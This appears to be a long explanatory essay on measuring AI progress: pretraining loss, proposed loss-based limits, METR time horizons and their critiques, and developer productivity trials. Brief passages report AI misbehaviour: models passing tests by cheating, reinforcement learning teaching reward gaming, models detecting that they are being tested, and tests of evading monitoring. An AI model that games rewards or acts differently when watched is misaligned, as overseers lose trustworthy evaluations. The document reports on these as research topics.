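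OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compares models' abilities with their loss on text from the company's code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. No one could tell from the 47% figure alone that a model would solve famous open problems.

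Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made the same point more bluntly in a remark that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pachocki still expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he admits he doesn't know what they will be. The loss range is precise, but there is no clear test of whether the forecast came true, because almost any impressive new ability would seem to confirm it.

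His other prediction is that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He reasons by analogy with mathematics, where progress came suddenly, and from the history of deep learning, where researchers missed simple ideas for years. This forecast may well be right, but it rests on judgment, even though it appears beside a chart of careful measurements. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematical results but questions whether lower loss caused them, since nearly everything about AI models improves over time and any two improving measures will be correlated.

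### The break of 2026

OpenAI's record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to this record, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

A standard scaling law suggests that a model's loss will fall more slowly over time. If computation grows by the same factor every year, the gap between the loss and the lowest value the formula allows shrinks by the same fraction every year, so the annual drop gets smaller. The annual drop could become seven times larger only if computation grew much faster than before or something outside the formula changed.

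The formula's constants apply to one method of designing a model, choosing its text and adjusting its parameters, and a better method produces a different curve. Chinchilla, for example, used a better balance of size and text, which by the corrected constants would have given Gopher's loss with about half the computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Better methods therefore had the same effect as a 2.8-fold increase in computation each year. The 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, equivalent to an increase of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold a year. Forecasters can predict loss precisely for a fixed method, but they know much less about how fast methods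 improve.

Small experiments can also undervalue a new method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical design that saves a tenth of the computation at 10^20 operations, but at 10^25 performs as well as the old design would with four times the computation. Because the benefit grows with scale, it raises b in the scaling law, here from 0.18 to about 0.20. A laboratory that tested the design only on small models might discard it, and one that adopted it would find its old forecasts too pessimistic.

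METR's two slopes can be translated into growth in computation, but this requires choosing two inputs, the floor and b, by judgment. With a floor of 0.5 and a b of 0.18, OpenAI's loss fell before 2026 as though computation had grown about 1.4 times a year with no change in method, and since then as though it had grown about 15 times a year. With a floor of 0.3, the figures are 1.2 and 5. OpenAI does not know the true floor, so none of these figures is very reliable. Still, the slow period looks at least as odd as the fast one, because on the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, better methods alone should have had the effect of more than 1.4 times growth a year.

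An ordinary explanation for this is that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining and then caught up, as gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research producing results at once. Spud appeared almost exactly where METR's line bends. The gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 was about five or six months, long enough for another large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and used computing capacity it already had. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

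OpenAI gives a similar explanation in a footnote, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and this also fits a long stall. Catching up at one company would not explain why benchmark progress has sped up at Anthropic as well, though benchmarks also reflect training after pretraining.

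Part of the bend could come from the way OpenAI measured loss. GPT-4o and later models divide text into tokens using a larger vocabulary than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. Suppose a passage has 250 tokens under the old scheme and a model's total loss on it is 225, or 0.90 per token. If the new scheme divides the passage into 225 longer tokens, an equally good model will have a loss of 1.00 per token. Unless OpenAI corrected for the change, some real progress around 2024 could be missing from the graph, which would make the early slope too shallow and the acceleration too large. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the graph's shape came from how loss was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out text to test on.

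At the pace since February 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's next range, between 0.70 and 0.68, in five or six months. At the earlier pace, it would take roughly three to three and a half years. The fast pace should fade over the next few base models if OpenAI was mostly catching up, but it could continue or even increase if AI is now improving pretraining substantially. Loss figures for those models would help distinguish between these explanations, provided OpenAI publishes them along with the computation each model used.

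### Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss

OpenAI published its record to support a proposal by Pachocki. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Kaplan responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks to basing limits on loss.

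First, pretraining loss doesn't measure most of what happens after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. This can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

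| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. These comparisons show that a forecaster who tracked only loss would have missed much of the progress of 2024 and 2025, but they cover too narrow a range of losses to show that a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 is unimportant.

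Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the measure. A company that wanted to stay within a limit would benefit from a high loss on the agreed text, and could get one by training on less text of that kind. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 show how easily this could work. Pachocki left them off the chart because their training data made their ability to predict code a poor guide to their general ability.

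The last objection is about safety. If a limit applied only to pretraining, developers might rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score in unwanted ways. IT之家 reports that models with larger pretraining scored lower for misaligned behavior in Anthropic's automated tests, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. This is weak support because the models differ in other ways and, as Kaplan cautions, better models are more likely to detect that they are being tested.

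OpenAI had already acknowledged the first problem, and also that laboratories using different data are hard to compare. Testing models on the same text partly solves the second problem. Microsoft, which divides text into tokens the same way OpenAI does, tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. For laboratories that divide text differently, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring loss per byte, which doesn't depend on how the text is divided.

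Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability indexes, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up research. These measures are closer to what people want to know, but they are harder to extrapolate. Pachocki points out that GPT-4 had largely exhausted the benchmarks from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3, so anyone tracking benchmark scores over a long period has to keep choosing new tests and deciding how to join them to the old ones. Measuring loss on a fixed text avoids most of those choices.

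## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon puts weak and strong models on one scale by measuring tasks in human working time. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Many forecasts of when AI will automate programming extrapolate the trend in time horizons.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and that AI is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. The term can mislead people into thinking that a model works by itself for two hours.

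### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The longest takes a person about 30 hours.

| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Choose which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
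| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data from one format to another | 56 minutes |
| Make a program that tests trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours |

METR first pays professionals with relevant skills to attempt the tasks. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. The original study used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Where METR has no reliable timing, a researcher estimates the length.

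Each AI model then attempts the same tasks several times, using tools such as a command line. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for attempts that passed by cheating.

METR next fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If t is the length of a task, the curve gives the chance of success as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The formula gives one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 60 minutes and β at 0.86, the model succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% time horizon, roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found.

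Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If the line's slope is 1.7 doublings a year, the horizon doubles about every seven months.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people around 50 minutes. They noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but a forum post, *METR time horizons*, points out that only six data points supported the faster trend.

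In January 2026 METR replaced some flawed tasks and added longer ones, bringing the total to about 230. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but was about 131 days for models released after 2023. The forum post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets.

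METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded task set as also nearly saturated. In May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published results on longer tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared.

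The horizon grew faster than the original trend. Starting from 50 minutes in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a seven-month doubling time gives about five and a half hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The measured horizon was a working week. Taken as 40 hours, that is about seven times as long and implies a doubling every 3.4 months. Some of the difference may come from the change in tasks.

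A related forecast failed sooner. Researchers measured how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning. Their median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the new model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

### From 16 hours to a month of work

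Kwa and colleagues extended their line to 167 hours, the working time in a month, and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. Anyone can redo the calculation from a newer starting point. If the current horizon is h hours and it doubles every d months, the wait in months is

d × log₂(167 / h)

The horizon has to double 3.4 times from 16 hours. That takes 24 months if it doubles every 7 months, and 12 months if it doubles every 3.5 months. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of Claude Mythos Preview's interval.

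| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if d = 7 | Wait if d = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 30 months | 15 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 24 months | 12 months |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 11 months | 6 months |

Projections from May 2026 have the horizon reaching a month of work between November 2026 and November 2028. Even the slowest combination gives a date near the start of the range that Kwa and colleagues gave. GPT-6 Astra's result narrows the projected dates somewhat. From 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would need about two more doublings to reach a month, which would take until spring 2027 at the recent pace or late 2027 at the old one.

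All of these dates depend on the choice of a 50% success rate, which is a judgment the data can't settle. At an 80% success rate, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was about 4 hours. Reaching 167 hours, or a month's work, from there takes 5.4 doublings, which is 38 months at the slow pace and 19 at the fast one. Someone who wants an AI to finish a month's work 80% of the time therefore has to wait at least seven months longer than someone who accepts 50%.

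What a month-long horizon would mean is also unclear. In a note published by METR, one of the study's main authors points out that all of the study's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who gets none. METR's tasks include no such feedback, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

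### How much depends on a few tasks

In 2025 the leading models' time horizons were between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in that range. If the tasks count equally, each one changes the success rate in that range by about 7 percentage points. For a model that solves half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 26 points either way. Repeating the attempts doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because the same 14 tasks may happen to suit one model.

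METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR warned that the estimate was "extremely noisy". The upper limit was the most uncertain part, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks and left too few failures to estimate that limit precisely.

METR also found a mistake in its calculation. Its fitting program penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the horizons of the strongest models. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every seven months, a 20% reduction delays forecasts by just over two months. That barely affects the forecasts, but it could easily change which of two models appears to be ahead.

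In a note on the correction, METR tried other reasonable choices, most of which also lowered recent results. One test counted every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this gave the model more successes. Under the formula, failures on very easy tasks are almost impossible, so a few of them make the whole fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the horizon. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and the horizon shorter.

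Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public changed most models' horizons by only 5 to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to a little over 7. A handful of machine learning tasks caused almost all of that drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at tasks of that type.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest therefore probably include many whose length METR has overestimated. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

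These errors affect the trend less than they affect the estimate for any one model. From GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew from about 2 seconds to 50 minutes, a factor of 1,500. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon were only 25 minutes, the doubling time over those six years would be 7.5 months instead of 6.8.

Uncertainty about the shape of the trend is a bigger problem for forecasts. An independent analyst fitted four curves to the revised data, which ran to December 2025. One had a constant doubling time, two accelerated and one levelled off. They fitted about equally well, with a Brier score of 0.067 each, but the curve that levels off almost never reaches tasks that take a month of work, while the others eventually do. One of the METR study's authors replied that the alternatives would probably fit badly if the data went back to 2019. The analyst then added the older AI models,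 and the four curves still fitted about equally well.

METR defends its use of an exponential curve by noting that it fits the original data much better than linear or hyperbolic growth, and that there has been no sign of a slowdown. It also acknowledges that a curve that levels off looks exponential in its early part, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to forecast with such a curve, but it also means that a good exponential fit can't show that growth will continue. The 2026 results do count against task length levelling off at a few hours.

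### Who the timed humans were

The most detailed criticism of the study concerns the people METR timed. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, most of the people timed on the main set of tasks came through METR employees' professional networks. There were 140 of them, and the study produced about three successful timings per task. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed. Witkin argues that only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, so most had a financial reason to work slowly.

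Many of the people attempting the tasks were also unfamiliar with the work. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR found that its own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors on problems from its code.

METR acknowledges that its times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project, and says a two-hour task is better understood as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Some of its other choices shorten the times, such as ignoring failed attempts, even though someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that.

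If METR had overestimated every task length by the same factor, forecasters could shift the trend line later without changing its slope. A factor of 5 is 2.3 doublings and a factor of 18 is 4.2, so AI would reach any given task length, measured in expert time, 16 to 29 months later at the old pace, or 8 to 15 months later at a doubling time of 3.5 months. Witkin replies that the error may not be constant. An expert can't choose a file much faster than anyone else, but may finish an eight-hour task in one hour. In that case, METR has overestimated long tasks by a larger factor than short ones, and the true trend is slower.

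Witkin is right about this in principle, but the effect on the long-run trend is modest. If METR's times are correct for tasks of a few seconds but five times too long for tasks of about an hour, the horizon grew by a factor of 300 between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 1,500, and the doubling time was about 9 months instead of 7. The faster trend since 2024 is more sensitive to such errors, because it covers a smaller range of task lengths and most of the longer tasks have only estimated times. METR's Tom Cunningham has made the same point about the apparent acceleration in 2025.

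Witkin also points out that the intervals ignore uncertainty about the human times, as METR confirms in a note. He is less convincing when he argues that training data inflated the results. By his count, about a third of the task families he could check in the main set have public solutions. When METR excluded its public tasks, the results changed little for most models, though his count may also include problems whose solutions appear elsewhere online. He goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing about AI's future from the study. Every model was measured against the same tasks and human times, and no flaw he identifies could explain the difference between a horizon of 2 seconds and one of 50 minutes.

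### Whether one scale makes sense

A more basic objection is that task length is the wrong scale. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and his fellow AI researcher Ernest Davis, praises the care that went into the tasks but calls the vertical axis arbitrary. The time a person needs to count words depends on the length of the passage, and different word-counting and question-answering tasks might have put GPT-4's horizon at 30 seconds or 20 minutes instead of 4 minutes. Marcus and Davis also ask where songwriting would go on the axis, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen took about five years to write "Hallelujah".

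The time a task takes humans clearly predicts AI success across METR's tasks as a whole, but only loosely for any one task. In the independent re-analysis, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as difficult for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success, even though price should roughly reflect the hours involved. The METR author who reported this wrote that he still didn't know why.

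Time horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. Growth was roughly exponential in the other fields too. Marcus and Davis are therefore right that a "16-hour" horizon does not cover everything a person can do in 16 hours, but the regular growth they distrusted does extend beyond software.

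Marcus returned to the subject in May 2026, after the Claude Mythos Preview result, with *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a graph built on it can't measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of current AI. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar rate, but they come from the same fitted curve and so provide little independent confirmation.

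METR has no usable data for much higher reliability levels, such as 99%. The example curve with β at 0.86 would make the 99% horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or around five minutes for a model whose 50% horizon is 16 hours. That figure is unreliable because models sometimes fail very short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. The METR author estimates that a proper measurement would need about 300 varied tasks in each length range, with almost none of them faulty, but METR has about 230 tasks in total.

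The same author thinks many people overstate how precise the horizons are, and wrote that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He still defends the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the resulting projection that AI will complete month-long tasks in 2030, which he considers the study's most important numbers. He wrote this about nine months after the original paper, and results from 2026 suggest that AI will reach that point before 2030.

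### Passing a test and doing the job

A program scores METR's tasks, but in most jobs a person decides whether the work is good enough. METR asked the maintainers of software projects to judge AI-written code that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real programming problems. They would have rejected about half of it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) attributes the rejections to poor code quality and failure to follow project conventions.

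This result can't be used to simply scale down the time horizon. If maintainers rejected half of the passing code at every task length, a model that passed every test would have only half its work accepted. Its 50% horizon would fall to zero, even though its code might need only small repairs. Maintainers also send back human contributors' first attempts, so a fairer comparison would measure how much work remains after the first review.

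METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that depend on judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

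AI agents have also done badly on whole research projects. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a test in which agents were given the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. The agents had proposed promising directions but dropped them based on poor data, and they answered criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course. Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

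However, real work is not always harder for AI than METR's tasks. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated that AI could handle some easily checked software projects around 20 times as long as the tasks in METR's tests. Much of the disagreement about time horizons is therefore about how much valuable work is easy to check.

### Records from inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses Google's and OpenAI's own records to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the AI's tools. Horizons on METR's scale, which he estimated from general capability scores, were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times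 as long as OpenAI's. He also finds that the gap is widening, but the evidence for this comes only from OpenAI because Google's chart covers a single period.

OpenAI and METR define task length differently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) groups tasks by the estimated time a human would need, without timing anyone. If that human is a researcher who knows the project, the tasks will look much shorter than on METR's scale. Applying the 5-to-18-fold difference between METR's engineers and its contractors would shrink the gap from 33 times to between 2 and 7 times.

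METR and OpenAI also define success differently. METR's programs check every answer, while OpenAI has an AI classifier judge what happened in real sessions and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI's latest figures count only tasks completed without human intervention, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. A researcher may step in to rescue the agent or only because they had a new idea, but in either case the task doesn't count as one the agent completed alone.

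A second post with the main title *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives success rates for March and October. The last two rows of the table below come from applying METR's formula to those rates, with task lengths set to 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
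| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is faster than METR's original trend and slower than its latest one. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because success improved more on the longer tasks and the curve became shallower. Naam's conclusion that progress inside OpenAI is slow therefore depends heavily on his choice of 80%. Any curve fitted to only two points is uncertain, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted OpenAI's results and this calculation uses them unadjusted.

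The average also combines kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs, 35% when they launched them and 25% when they wrote code for the systems that serve models to users. A change in the mix of tasks could therefore change the overall rate even if the agents stayed the same. OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement might come from changes in what researchers delegated, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la …* (2026). Such changes could also make the improvement look smaller than it is, if researchers hand over harder work of the same length as they come to trust the agents.

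In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, according to OpenAI's own records, its agents were finishing without help only about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they received. This is consistent with the announcement, because OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction, but someone who read only the announcement might expect the agents to be far more independent.

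A constant 33-fold gap between METR's scale and company work would equal five doublings, a delay of about three years at the original pace or a year and a half at the latest one. Naam accepts that exponential growth can overcome even a large fixed gap, so his claim that the gap is growing matters more than its present size. OpenAI and Google could test that claim by drawing a random sample of the tasks their researchers delegate, timing outside contractors on them, and publishing the times every few months.

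## How much faster programmers feel and how much faster they are

Time horizons describe the work AI can do by itself. Most programmers who use AI still do part of the work, so forecasters also want to know the uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or a company's work. The easiest way to estimate it is to ask people how much faster they have become. In 2025 METR ran an experiment that recorded both how much faster programmers believed AI made them and how long they took.

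### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

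| | Change in time with AI | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less | 1.64 times |
| Forecast by 54 AI experts | 38% less | 1.61 times |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32 times |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 1.25 times |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84 times |

The confidence interval for the measured increase in time runs from 2% to 39%. The economists and AI experts knew the trial's design and which projects it covered, and most could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast, but their forecasts were less accurate than the developers'.

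METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers". The interval supports that view. If AI increased the time taken by only 2%, the low end of the interval, it hardly slowed developers down, but their belief was still wrong by 22 percentage points.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They could tell a long task from a short one but misjudged how AI affected the time either would take. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Some also found that the work took less effort with AI, which may have made it seem quicker.

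### Why the coin flips matter

To know how much time AI saved on a task, a developer would have to know how long the same task would have taken without it. Nobody observes that, so developers answering a survey can only estimate it. Comparing the tasks they did with AI in their ordinary work to those they did without it doesn't solve the problem, because they choose when to use it. If they use AI mainly on easy tasks, it will seem to save time even if it doesn't.

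Because a coin flip assigned the tasks regardless of difficulty, the two groups can differ only by chance, apart from the use of AI. The confidence interval accounts for chance, so the trial supports a claim that AI caused the slowdown, which no survey could do.

On a simple comparison of averages, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer. But by the developers' forecasts, those tasks happened to be slightly harder, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 19%. The analysts chose this adjustment, but it uses forecasts made before the coin flips, and other reasonable methods also showed a slowdown.

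Becker and colleagues also had the developers define the tasks in advance. Studies that count output, such as lines of code, have found gains of 14% to 51% from AI, but people can write longer code or split one change into several without getting more done. In the trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI, so anyone counting lines would have concluded that AI made the developers much more productive.

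The trial's measurements also relied on self-reports, since the developers recorded their own hours. But remembering how long a task took is much easier than imagining how long it would have taken in other circumstances, and Becker and colleagues could compare many of the reported times with screen recordings. The developers also knew when they were using AI. Some felt the experiment had led them to use it too much, but they slowed down about as much as the others.

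### What the trial does not show

Sixteen people working on code they knew well can't represent all programmers. The developers slowed down more on tasks they knew better, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The same tools might have greatly helped someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers who built a very basic web server got a 56% speedup from AI. Both results could be right for the settings they were measured in.

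The trial also provides little evidence about later tools. It ended in June 2025, and the leading models' time horizons have grown many times longer since then. Applying the 19% slowdown to today's AI means extrapolating from a single data point against a strong trend.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who supplied more than 800 tasks. In the results published in February (METR, 2026), the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. By these estimates, the returning developers were about 1.2 times as fast with AI and the new ones about 1.04 times as fast, but both intervals include zero change.

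METR thinks the measured speedup was probably smaller than the true one because of selection bias, which arises when the people or cases in a study differ systematically from those it is meant to describe. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

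Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would cut the time by 5% on eight of them and by 80% on the other two, reducing the total from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%. If the developer leaves the two tasks where AI helps most out of the experiment, the measured saving will be only 5%. Assigning the remaining eight tasks by coin flip still gives the right estimate for those tasks, but it understates the saving across all of the developer's work.

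*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate the size of this bias. AI cut task time by about 6% in the whole sample, by about 12% on tasks where the developer had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. Assumptions meant to correct for the missing people and tasks raise the overall estimate to about 20%. The analyst chose values that favor a large speedup, so the 20% shows how much selection could matter and is not a best guess.

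The second experiment had other problems. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how much time they had spent on any one task. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI. Both problems will probably get worse as AI improves, because people who rely more on a tool are less willing to give it up for an experiment.

In the follow-up, the estimate for the original developers moved from 19% more time with AI to 18% less. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, wrongly states that this estimate was essentially unchanged. The data are too weak to show exactly how much it changed, but they don't support the claim that AI was still slowing those developers down.

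### Surveys of speed and value

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem, because nobody has to give up AI to answer one. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, the median answers ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times.

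The value AI adds matters more for a forecast of AI progress than how much it speeds up a task, and the two differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might spend an hour with AI on an interactive chart that would have taken 20 hours by hand. That is a twentyfold speedup, but the researcher would never have made the chart without AI, and it may be worth no more than an hour or two of ordinary work.

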